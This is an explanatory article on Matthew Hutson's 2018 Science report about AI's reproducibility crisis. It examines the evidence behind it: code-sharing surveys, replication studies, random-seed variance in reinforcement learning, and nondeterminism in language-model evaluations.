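# Matthew Hutson's 2018 Science article on AI's reproducibility crisis

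## What did Hutson's article report?

In its issue of 16 February 2018, *Science* published *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis*, a news article by the science journalist Matthew Hutson (volume 359, pages 725–726). He reported that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often could not reproduce their colleagues' published results. Many researchers did not share their code, and an AI system's performance could depend on training details that the published papers left out. The occasion for the article was the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which had met in New Orleans the week before with reproducibility on its agenda.

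*Science* also published the report on its website as *Missing data hinder replication of artificial intelligence studies*. The online version has its own DOI, a permanent identifier for an article, and some later authors have listed the two versions as separate works.

Hutson is a freelance science writer in New York City, according to his author note at Scientific American. He covers psychology and AI, among other subjects, and proto.life lists The New Yorker and *Science* among the places he writes for. Fundación Bankinter's short profile, *Matthew Hutson*, lists a degree in cognitive neuroscience from Brown University, a master's in science writing from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a thesis on AI and creativity, and a past job as news editor of Psychology Today. That job may help explain why he chose psychology as his comparison.

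### The speech-recognition baseline

Hutson opened with a 2017 attempt by a group at the University of Montreal to reproduce a well-known scientist's algorithm. The group wanted to compare its own new speech recognition algorithm with this baseline, an existing method used as the yardstick for a new one (Hutson's word was "benchmark"). The scientist had not published the source code, the human-readable program that implements a method or runs an experiment, so the group had to rebuild the baseline from the description in the paper. Nan Rosemary Ke, a doctoral student in the lab, told Hutson that they worked at it for two months and never came close to the published performance.

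A group without the original baseline can quote the published score and hope that the original team tested under the same conditions. Or it can run its own rebuilt copy, in which case any mistake in the copy makes the new algorithm look better than it is. If the copy scores below the published result, the group has no good way to tell whether it made an error, the paper left out a necessary step, or the published score was a fluke. Ke suspected that the paper had left something out. She guessed that her group did not know enough about how the original team had trained the baseline.

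The story rests on one interview. Ke declined to name the scientist behind the baseline, so readers could not check it for themselves.

Hutson used "reproducibility" in his title and "replication" in his text for the same problem. Some bodies, such as the Association for Computing Machinery, distinguish the two terms. Semmelrock, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* that the association calls a result reproducible when a different team gets it with the same experimental set-up, and replicable when the set-up is different too. By those definitions, Ke's group was attempting a replication. A broader definition suits Hutson's article better. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, call a result reproducible if independent investigators can draw the same conclusions by following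 whatever documentation the original team shared. That documentation may be the text of the paper alone, the text with either the code or the data, or all three. If a rebuilt baseline scores slightly differently but still beats the methods that the original beat, the conclusion stands. Ke's group had a more serious problem than a slight difference, because its score fell well short of the published one.

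### The argument

Hutson wrote that the most basic problem was that researchers often did not share their code. He cited a survey of 400 conference papers that Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, had presented at the AAAI meeting. Of those papers, 6% shared code, about a third shared test data, and about half gave pseudocode, a short summary of an algorithm's steps that can't be run as a program. Hutson added, without naming a source, that AI papers in journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, often lacked code too.

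Hutson then listed the reasons researchers gave for not sharing their code. The code might be unfinished, a company might own it, or its author might want to stay ahead of competitors. It might depend on other unpublished code. It might also have been lost on a crashed disk or a stolen laptop, an explanation that Nicolas Rougier, a computational neuroscientist at the French institute Inria, compared to the dog eating one's homework.

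These reasons came from conversations, and Hutson gave no figures for how common each one was. Their frequency matters because they call for different remedies. A conference that requires code at submission would prevent most losses of programs and push authors to tidy up unfinished ones, but it could do much less about code that belongs to an employer. Semmelrock and colleagues' 2023 survey makes a similar distinction between academics, who have too little reward for the extra work of making results reproducible, and companies, which stand to lose a competitive advantage.

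Hutson reported that publishing code would not fully solve the reproducibility problem in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by learning from data or experience. The outcome of training depends on the data, on chance, and on hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. Chance plays a part because a training run usually draws on random numbers, for instance to set a network's starting values. The random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines those draws, so the same code and data can produce a different score with a new seed.

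As a result, Ke told Hutson, a researcher can get "really, really lucky" with one run, and "That's usually what people report." Suppose a team trains its system ten times and publishes the best score. Another team that runs the identical program once will probably get a lower score, even though nobody has made a mistake or hidden anything. Ke gave no figures for how common this is, but *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) also lists it as a problem, noting that researchers may publish only their best test run when they should report averages and variances. Hutson also cited experimental evidence of the sensitivity itself. Peter Henderson, then at McGill University, had shown at the AAAI meeting that algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, could perform well or badly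 depending on the seed and the hyperparameters.

The article relies mainly on two pieces of research, Gundersen's survey and Henderson's experiments. Most of the rest is testimony, and much of the testimony about remedies came from people with a stake in them. John Schulman of OpenAI, who had helped to create the test bed Gym, explained how it had made experiments easier to compare. Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology, who had built OpenML, a repository for the details of experiments, told Hutson that many of those details never reach the paper. IBM had presented its own tool for rebuilding unpublished code from research papers. Rougier had helped to found ReScience, a journal for replications, and Ke was helping to organise a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce conference submissions. Their involvement doesn't make what they said wrong, but the article offered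 little evidence at that point on whether these projects worked.

Hutson ended with the incentives, which his sources thought still worked against reproducibility. Researchers had no time to test an algorithm under every condition and no room in a paper to list every hyperparameter they had tried. They felt pressure to publish fast because so many competing papers went online each day without peer review. Researchers who failed to reproduce a result often said nothing. Rougier had heard of failed attempts that were never submitted to his journal, which he attributed to young researchers not wanting to be seen criticising senior ones. Hutson's own reporting included an example, Ke's refusal to name the scientist behind her baseline. If Rougier was right, the published replications made research look more reproducible than it was, because people discussed the failures only in private. The article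 closes with Gundersen calling for a change of culture. "It's not about shaming," he said. "It's just about being honest."

### Who called it a crisis?

Hutson made the article's strongest claim himself, writing that AI was "grappling with a replication crisis" much like those in psychology and medicine over the previous decade. None of the six researchers he quoted by name used the word "crisis" in the remarks he printed. They spoke of missing details, lucky runs, undocumented decisions and poor experimental procedure. Rougier came closest to a general judgment, saying that outsiders might think code guarantees reproducibility, but that this was far from true. The abstract of *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis* (2018), as recorded in the ADS database, includes Rougier's "Far from it" without his name, so it reads as if it were the journal's own statement.

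The print subtitle makes a weaker claim than the title: unpublished code and sensitivity to training conditions "make many claims hard to verify". Such claims may still be true, and the comparison with psychology is weakest here. By 2015, psychologists had rerun many published experiments and counted how many held up. Hutson had no such count for AI, because Gundersen's survey measured what papers documented and nobody in the article had rerun a broad sample of AI studies.

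Gundersen later used the word "crisis" himself, asking readers of the AAAI's online magazine to repeat after him that "The reproducibility crisis is real, also for AI." He began his case with a 2016 *Nature* poll in which 52% of 1,576 researchers saw a significant crisis. The poll covered science in general and recorded researchers' opinions.

### How others used the article

The technology news site Futurism covered the article in a short item, *The specter of replication*, which went almost at once to Gundersen's figures, starting with the 6%. The item kept Ke's remark about lucky runs and the list of reasons for missing code, but left out Ke's two months of work, Henderson's experiments and all the tools and replication efforts. As a result, it was mainly about secrecy. Hutson had written that key results were difficult to reproduce, but Futurism said the missing code had made reproducing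 them "largely impossible". The writer also worried that an AI might behave differently when given new data. That is a reasonable concern about whether a system works outside the laboratory, but it is a separate question from whether its published result was sound.

Academic authors changed the article's claims in other ways. In their 2023 survey, Semmelrock and colleagues list the print and online versions as separate works. They cite the print version for the existence of a crisis, and write that unpublished code and sensitivity to training conditions make existing publications "nearly impossible" to reproduce, where the article's subtitle had "hard to verify". They cite the online version as "a study" that found that only a third of researchers share data and fewer share code. That finding came from a study by Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo, which the survey also cites, but for a different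 point.

Semmelrock and colleagues' 2024 review repeats the one-third figure, again in the present tense and credited to the online news story, without indicating that it is old. Hutson's numbers described papers from a few years before 2018. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) found that by 2024, 69% of empirical papers at five leading AI conferences came with open code.

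Gundersen, who supplied the article's best-known number, has since cited the article at least twice. In 2022, he and his colleagues cited it for the "recognition of a reproducibility crisis in AI", which they said led to community-wide efforts such as checklists and reproducibility challenges. The timing only partly fits, since Hutson had reported that one such challenge and a replication journal were already running. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) cited Hutson for the statement that AI research "is not spared", and its abstract said that the extent of the problem in AI was "not yet fully understood". These statements are compatible, because Hutson's article is good evidence that the problem existed and that people in the field were worried about it, but poor evidence of the problem's size.

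### Hutson's later reports

Hutson wrote about the rigour of AI research again within three months. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (2018) reported the charge by Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, that machine learning had become a kind of alchemy. Rahimi argued that researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others failed, and that they had no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another. He and his collaborators had presented examples and proposed remedies at a conference in Vancouver on 30 April. The report's abstract usefully separates this complaint from the reproducibility problem. Even if a team published everything and others matched its score, researchers might still be unable to explain which part of the design had produced that score.

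In May 2020 Hutson reported on apparent advances that had disappeared under a fair comparison. Slashdot's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* (2020), which reprinted part of the story under its online title, includes two of the cases. Researchers had tested recommendation systems built on neural networks and found that six did no better than properly tuned versions of much simpler methods from years earlier. Kevin Musgrave of Cornell University had compared a dozen loss functions, the part of an algorithm that defines its objective mathematically, on an image-retrieval task. He found that, contrary to their developers' claims, accuracy had not improved since 2006.

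Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* used Hutson's 2020 report to argue against expectations for AI as a whole, though his examples came from a few subfields such as information retrieval and product recommendation. The examples mainly concern baselines, the older methods that new ones are compared with. Ke's group in Montreal could not rebuild its baseline because the code was missing, so the comparison could not go ahead. In the 2020 cases, the older methods could be run, but researchers had compared the newer ones with less carefully tuned versions of them. Gundersen and colleagues list this as a separate source of false conclusions in their 2022 review, noting that researchers often tune their favoured algorithm to get the best possible result and leave the baseline alone.

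## How much code and data was missing, and did it matter?

Hutson's figures on code and data come from a survey by Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), *State of the Art*. They took 400 papers from two large conferences, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the AAAI conference, with 100 each from IJCAI 2013, AAAI 2014, IJCAI 2016 and AAAI 2016. They analyzed the 325 empirical papers, which reported experiments, and left out the 75 theoretical ones.

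The survey began as a master's thesis that Gundersen supervised. In *Research method in AI*, Kjensmo (2017) explains that he checked documentation because rerunning experiments would have taken far more work and shrunk the sample. He estimated ten to twelve minutes per paper, enough to search the file for key terms, skim the experiment sections and follow any links to code or data.

### Sixteen items and six scores

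Gundersen and Kjensmo recorded 16 yes-or-no items for each empirical paper, in three groups:

- **Method (5 items):** an explicit statement of the problem, the objective, the research method and the research questions, plus pseudocode.
- **Data (4 items):** the training set, from which a system learns; the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings; the test set, on which they measure performance; and the system's actual outputs.
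- **Experiment (7 items):** the hypothesis, the predictions, the code for the method, the code for the experiment, the hardware, the supporting software, and the set-up, including hyperparameters.

They then scored each paper for three degrees of reproducibility, which they call R1, R2 and R3. In R1, another team reruns the original code on the original data. In R2, the team writes its own code but uses the original data, and in R3 both the code and the data are new. R3 requires only a description of the method, so its score uses the five method items. The R2 score adds the four data items, and the R1 score uses all 16.

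Under the strict version of the scores, a paper passes only if it has every item required. No paper passed at any of the three degrees, because all three require the five method items and no paper had all five (about 90% had two or fewer). A paper could therefore have complete code and data and still fail because it didn't explicitly state a research question.

The averaged version gives partial credit. It takes the share of items present in each group and averages the shares:

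- R1D = (method + data + experiment) / 3
- R2D = (method + data) / 2
- R3D = method

A hypothetical paper states its problem and gives pseudocode (2 of 5, or 0.40), shares its training and test sets (2 of 4, or 0.50), and lists its hardware and hyperparameters (2 of 7, or 0.29). Its R3D is 0.40, its R2D is (0.40 + 0.50) / 2, or 0.45, and its R1D is (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.29) / 3, or about 0.40. The real papers scored lower, with means of 0.24 for R1D, 0.25 for R2D and 0.26 for R3D, so a typical paper documented about a quarter of the items in the survey.

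Oddly, the weighting means that releasing the method's code would raise the imaginary paper's R1D by about 0.05, less than the roughly 0.07 it would gain from a sentence stating its research question. R2D and R3D exclude code. The counts for individual items are therefore more useful than the scores for measuring unshared code, which Hutson called the most basic problem.

### Checking Hutson's figures

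Two of Hutson's three figures are close to Kjensmo's counts. Pseudocode appeared in 54.5% of the empirical papers, which fits Hutson's "about half". Test data were available for 97 of the 325 papers, or 29.8%, slightly under the third he reported. Most papers that shared data used a public dataset, so the data figure mainly reflects how common public datasets were rather than how often researchers released their own data.

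The 6% for code is harder to match. Gundersen, Gil and Aha give 8% for the same survey in *On Reproducible AI*, an AI Magazine article from later in 2018. The two figures may use different denominators, because Kjensmo counted 26 papers with code for the method, which is 8.0% of the 325 empirical papers but 6.5% of all 400. Or they may count different kinds of code, because 18 papers, eight fewer, shared code for running the experiment, which is 5.5% of 325 and rounds to 6%. Both explanations are inferences from the counts. Hutson's figure for test data slightly favours the second, since 97 papers are close to a third of 325 but only about a quarter of 400.

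Anyone hoping to rerun an experiment exactly would want the code for the method, the code for the experiment and all the necessary data. Only 10 papers, or 3.1%, came with all three.

These numbers describe two conference series, and other parts of the field did better. *DLPaper2Code* (Sethi, Sankaran and colleagues, 2017) reported that 101 of 567 papers (about 18%) at NIPS 2016, a leading machine learning conference, had public code. Kjensmo found code for the method in about 10% of the empirical papers from AAAI and IJCAI that year.

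Kjensmo's data also help rule out conference policy and company ownership as the main explanations for the missing code. IJCAI discouraged authors from linking to supplementary material, partly to protect anonymous review, but AAAI allowed supplements and its authors shared code at about the same rate. Hutson listed company ownership as one reason for missing code, but 265 of the 325 papers came solely from academic institutions, and 242 of those lacked code for the method.

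### Limits of the survey

Gundersen and Kjensmo's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that documentation practices "render most of the reported research results irreproducible". They had reproduced no results and had not tested whether a competent team could manage without the missing items. They also acknowledged that they had not checked whether the descriptions of experiments were detailed enough to use.

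Later descriptions overstated the survey's findings even more. Gundersen and colleagues wrote in their replication study that the survey had indirectly estimated the reproducibility of AAAI and IJCAI research at 26%. But 0.26 is the average share of method items that a paper documented, not a share of papers, and it doesn't depend on whether the results were sound.

Several items also depended on explicit wording. Kjensmo searched for terms such as "hypothesis" and "research question", so a paper could test a clear hypothesis and still score zero for it. He noticed the same problem with an extra item outside the 16. Almost every paper described its contribution, but only 46.8% used the term. Gundersen's essay for the OECD, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, still cites the survey's low counts for research questions (6%) and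 hypotheses (5%) as being in line with a suggestion that 70% of AI research is irreproducible. The counts are weak support for that claim because they include only explicit statements.

At least half of the IJCAI 2013 sample was not random. The survey reused papers from the conference's track on software agents that Gundersen had already surveyed, 50 of them according to the conference paper and 58 according to the thesis. The non-random sampling weakens the survey's one sign of progress, a rise in mean R1D from 0.21 for the 2013 and 2014 papers to 0.27 for the 2016 papers. Gundersen and Kjensmo counted this as an improvement, but Kjensmo's thesis had found no improvement when it compared the sharing of code and data item by item. He warned that an apparent increase in shared test data at IJCAI could be a product of the uneven sampling.

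### Reproducing papers with and without code

Gundersen and colleagues tested whether missing code matters by trying to reproduce some AI papers with the original code and others without it. The final version of their study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. They listed the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight of the 30 because these required new data or special hardware. They found both code and data for seven of the remaining 22, and only data for the other 15. They spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact the original authors.

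| Materials found | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers with code (86%) and five of the 15 without (33%). The gap is large, but the sample is tiny. If code made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples. One fewer success among the seven papers with code would lower the 86% to 71%. Authors who publish their code may also be more careful, and this comparison can't separate the effect of that care from the effect of having the code.

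Other evidence suggests that 86% is too high as a general rate. Gundersen and colleagues themselves mention a 2022 study in which Arvan, Pina and Parde tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers that had open code and data, and succeeded with two (25%).

The labels in the table can also mislead. Gundersen and colleagues counted a paper as reproduced if every experiment they completed agreed with the original, however few they completed. For one of the six "reproduced" papers, they completed only one of ten experiments. They completed all 46 experiments in another paper and about three quarters agreed, but it counts as only partly reproduced. A third paper, with 68 experiments, got the same label because one of the eight they completed agreed.

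The team also seems to have had trouble applying these rules. The abstract and the published table of outcomes both report six full and five partial successes. In the preprint by Gundersen and colleagues, the abstract is identical, but the table lists one full success and nine partial ones. Most of the differences concern papers whose completed experiments all agreed with the original but which had other experiments that were not completed. The preprint also marks one paper as a failure even though none of its completed experiments disagreed with the original. The published labels are preferable because they follow the study's stated rules.

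The time limit affected the papers without code most. The team ran out of time on ten of those 15, compared with two of the seven that had code. Of the five papers with no result, three ran out of time and two had descriptions too unclear to work from. A longer limit might have produced more successes. The experiment therefore partly measured how much work missing code creates for the next team, as Ke's two months in Montreal also illustrate.

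Gundersen and colleagues were surprised that the quality of the code seemed not to matter. Reproductions rarely failed when the code was incomplete or poorly documented, but often failed when the data was poorly documented. All five reproductions failed or gave no result where the dataset online differed from the one in the paper, as did all four where the paper did not explain how the authors had divided their data. The result for data is plausible, though based on few cases. The result for code is weaker because flaws in shared code mostly arise in papers that share code, and six of those seven reproductions succeeded, so almost any flaw in that group would have looked harmless.

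### Raff's 255 reimplementations

In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff asked whether warnings of a reproducibility crisis in AI were true. His 2019 study covered 255 papers. According to Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet's *Position* (2026), Raff wrote his own implementation of each paper without consulting the official code, even when it existed, and counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up. He reproduced 63.5% of the papers, and the rate was about 85% when the original authors helped.

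Raff's success rate of 63.5% is nearly twice the 33% that Gundersen and colleagues achieved without code, but he worked under very different conditions. He worked over several years and chose papers relevant to his own software library, which, Gundersen and colleagues point out, favoured statistical methods. Each reimplementation would have made the next one easier. Gundersen and colleagues think his rate is probably an overestimate for machine learning, and add that his paper leaves unclear how he judged whether a claim held up. Their own team covered a wide range of topics it knew less about and had a week's work per paper. Its sample of famous papers was also not very typical.

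Raff's result is still the best evidence that a paper without code can be reproducible. An experienced researcher with enough time could rebuild most of the methods he tried from the text. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the strongest predictor of success in Raff's study was readability, meaning clear implementation details and informative pseudocode. Kjensmo had recorded only whether pseudocode was present.

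A successful reimplementation is also stronger evidence than a successful rerun. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that published code sometimes differs from what the paper describes, or contains mistakes that the paper doesn't reveal, such as training a system on its own test data. A team that reruns the code will repeat the mistake and get the same score, while a team that works from the text probably won't. But a failed reimplementation is hard to interpret, as Ke's group found. Shared code lets the second team look for where its version differs from the original. Without it, Raff's unsuccessful attempts, more than a third of the total, don't establish that the original claims were wrong.

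### Programs that rebuild missing code

If the text of a paper holds most of what a programmer needs, software might do the rebuilding. This was the idea behind the IBM tool that Hutson mentioned. Sethi and colleagues designed DLPaper2Code for deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The tool works in five steps:

1. It extracts every figure and table from the PDF of a paper.
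2. Classifiers pick out those that show the design of a network, and discard result charts and sample images.
3. For a diagram, image-processing software finds the boxes and the arrows between them, and text recognition reads the label in each box. For a table, the program matches rows or columns to a list of known layer types.
4. The program stores the design as a graph of connected layers that doesn't depend on any programming library.
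5. Templates convert the graph into code for Keras and Caffe, two libraries for building neural networks.

The accuracy figure of over 93% is for extracting the content of diagrams, and the team measured it on simulated ones. They generated about 216,000 valid network designs at random and used Keras and Caffe to draw them, so they knew the correct answer for every picture. They had no such answers for real papers, and they acknowledged that this made evaluating the code generated from those papers debatable. Diagrams in real papers follow no common format. The tool also missed any design that authors described only in prose.

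A network diagram shows the layers and how they connect, but it seldom shows how the researchers prepared their data, which learning rate they used or when they stopped training. Even a perfect diagram might not have been enough for Ke's group to reproduce the results.

Sethi and colleagues described a public website where users could rate and correct automatically generated designs for 5,000 papers. But when the team presented the work at the AAAI meeting, the feature was still a proof of concept and not open to outside users. IBM also listed extracting designs from papers as a feature of DARVIZ, its drag-and-drop program for building neural networks.

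Language models have since made a broader approach possible. Paper2Code, whose name is similar to that of IBM's tool, uses several cooperating language-model agents to generate code from the paper alone. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that it had a replication rate of roughly 45% on a public benchmark. They mention this alongside Raff's 63.5%, but the two figures come from different papers and different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how far software is from matching a human expert. Language models have also improved quickly, so 45% is better read as an early result than as the current limit.

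Such agents can read the prose as well as the diagrams, so they can use any training details the authors wrote down. They can greatly reduce the work of reimplementation, and the 2025 replication study suggests that this extra work was a large part of the harm done by missing code. But if the authors left out a necessary setting, an agent has to guess it.

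## Why could the same algorithm give different results?

Henderson's experiments, Hutson's other main piece of evidence, showed that the same program can score much higher on one run than on the next, a problem that sharing code doesn't solve.

### How chance enters a training run

The half-cheetah, a standard test in reinforcement learning, is a simulated two-legged body that collects reward for running forward. A neural network controls its joints, and training goes roughly like this:

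1. The program fills the network with random numbers, its starting weights.
2. The simulator places the cheetah in a starting pose that varies slightly from one attempt to the next.
3. The network chooses movements, and the algorithm adds some randomness so that the cheetah tries things it otherwise wouldn't. This is called exploration.
4. The program draws batches of the recorded experience in random order and adjusts the weights to make rewarding movements more likely.
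5. The adjusted network controls the next attempt, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

In reinforcement learning, each version of the network generates the data that the next version learns from, so small early differences can grow. This affects image classification less, because researchers fix the training data in advance and chance enters mainly through the starting weights and the order of the data. Reusing a random seed repeats the same random draws, at least on identical hardware and software, but the resulting run may not be typical.

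Hyperparameters and details of the code add to the variation. Two programmers who follow the same paper may scale the inputs differently or use different methods to predict future reward.

### Henderson's experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues measured these effects for four algorithms, TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR. They used simulated bodies from Gym, OpenAI's collection of test environments, and usually ran each condition five times with different seeds. They scored performance by the average return, where a return is the total reward collected in one attempt. The table gives some of their half-cheetah results, with standard errors, for two sizes of the policy network, which chooses the movements.

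| Algorithm and codebase | Two layers of 64 units | Layers of 400 and 300 units |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,201 ± 323 | −1,180 ± 444 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 5,579 ± 354 |
| TRPO, original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 1,791 ± 224 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 738 ± 240 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | −155 ± 188 |

The larger network ruined PPO's performance but, if anything, improved DDPG's. PPO is designed to keep each update to the policy small, but Henderson and colleagues found that updates with the larger network changed the policy about 33 times as much on average. They suggest that a larger network may need a different learning rate or a tighter limit on updates. The collapse therefore shows only that changing one setting and leaving the rest alone can make a baseline perform badly, not that PPO works badly with large networks.

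The three TRPO codebases gave 1,939, 834 and 205 under nearly the same default settings. A team testing a new algorithm would have found 205 much easier to beat than 1,939. The rllab code differed in predicting future reward with a linear function instead of a neural network, and in a direct comparison of the codebases Henderson and colleagues gave rllab and the original code larger batches. Five runs are too few to separate 834 from 205, since the gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error. In a separate experiment, also with default settings and apparently the Baselines code, TRPO averaged about 1,255 on the same task. Henderson and colleagues don't explain why this is so far from 205.

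### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

In another experiment, they ran TRPO on the half-cheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group, which plot return against training time. The two averaged curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter around them, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

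That p-value, 0.16%, is too small. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the supplement describes the team's split as random, though the main text doesn't explain how it was chosen. Even the most lopsided split would come up once in 126 random draws, or 0.8% of the time, so a gap at least this large can't be less likely than that. The p-value is probably too small because the team averaged the test over the whole of training. Neighbouring points on a learning curve aren't independent, because each network is a slightly altered copy of the one before, so hundreds of points from ten runs provide only ten runs' worth of evidence.

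The earlier workshop paper *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) reported the same figures. It also reported the same exercise for Hopper, a one-legged body, and found no significant difference (p = 0.18). The two results show that five runs can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG on the half-cheetah and compared them, so any difference a test found was a false alarm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal scatter, gave a false alarm slightly more than 5% of the time, close to its intended rate. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty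 by resampling the runs, did so about 10% of the time.

Missing a real improvement was a bigger risk. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG whose scores averaged 3,523 and 4,905 over five runs. They calculated that a five-run comparison would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and a ten-run comparison 19% of the time.

### The lucky run

These error rates assume that researchers report all their runs, but Ke told Hutson that people usually report the lucky one. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter.

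Suppose an algorithm's returns are roughly normal, with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 500. That spread is realistic, since the standard errors in the table imply standard deviations of about 310 to 720 for TRPO and PPO with the smaller network. The expected best of *n* runs is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is about 1.16 for five runs and 1.54 for ten:

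- best of 5: 2,000 + 1.16 × 500 ≈ 2,580
- best of 10: 2,000 + 1.54 × 500 ≈ 2,770

The second figure is 38% higher even though the method hasn't changed. Another team that runs the same program once has about a 6% chance of reaching 2,770. Choosing the best run also favours algorithms with more variable results. With a standard deviation of 1,000 and the same mean, the best of ten runs would average about 3,540.

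Averaging several of the best runs reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. In this example, the top three of ten would average about 2,530. Of the seven earlier works that Henderson and colleagues list, two reported results this way, one using its top five runs and the other its top two or three. The remaining five averaged three to nine runs. Islam and colleagues add that several codebases included a program to search for the best seed. So the practice Ke described was real, but this short list doesn't support her "usually". The list would also miss anyone who picked the best run without saying so.

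### What reporting rules, Gym and OpenML could fix

Henderson and colleagues advised researchers to report every hyperparameter, implementation detail and evaluation method for both the new algorithm and the baseline. They also asked for published code, confidence intervals, significance tests and many runs with different seeds, though they declined to say how many runs were enough.

Averaging all the runs addresses the lucky-run problem, but it doesn't help with a badly tuned baseline, which will score poorly on every seed. Henderson and colleagues therefore also wanted researchers to check that a baseline matches its published performance. Colas and colleagues corrected some of their statistical advice. They pointed out that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Henderson's group had suggested, can show that two sets of results differ but not which algorithm is better. They also advised against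 using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

Gym gave researchers the same simulated bodies and reward rules, so two teams could be sure they were attempting the same task. It didn't standardise the training code or the settings, and all the variation in the table above occurred inside Gym. Researchers could also choose tasks that suited their algorithms. For example, DDPG had the highest average of the four algorithms on the half-cheetah and the lowest on Hopper. Even a respectable score could be misleading, because a simulated swimmer could collect a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. OpenAI later stopped maintaining Gym, and since 2022 the non-profit Farama Foundation has developed a successor called Gymnasium.

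OpenML lets researchers record their experiments by uploading a dataset, a fixed division into training and test data, the program, its settings and the results of each run. This preserves details that don't fit in a paper, and it would expose a lucky run if the team uploaded all the others too. But OpenML can't make teams upload every run, and it has mostly served conventional machine learning on tables of data, where runs take little computing power. It was still operating in 2025, more than a decade after its launch.

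### The same problem in language models

Chance also affects tests of language models after training. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by picking at random from a list of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. So the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on mathematics problems with 20 seeds each. One test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, but their main results mostly show 2 to 9 points on AIME'24 (ten seeds per model) and usually less than 2 on a 500-question test (three seeds per model).

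Those smaller figures are still large enough to erase some published gains. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them on AIME'24, the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for the model they were built on. None of the differences was statistically significant. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%, and its improvement held up. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running tests this small with at least ten seeds.

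They also found that one model's scores varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Some of that variation may still be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 6 points and ten runs on each cluster, the best and worst of five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4 points.

Hardware can change a model's answers even without random draws. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) set the temperature to zero, so the model always took the most likely token, and varied only the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the number of questions handled at once. Across 12 set-ups, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

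The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different hardware adds numbers in a different order. In one example, the probability of the next token was about 50% for "know" and 44% for "have" on one set-up, but on another "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the variation almost disappeared, but the calculations took more memory and time.

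Longer tasks leave more room for runs to diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents attempt 500 software repairs, ten times in each of 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't reliably reduce the variation. At the typical level of noise, a researcher would need about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, so a 2-point lead based on one run each is weak evidence.

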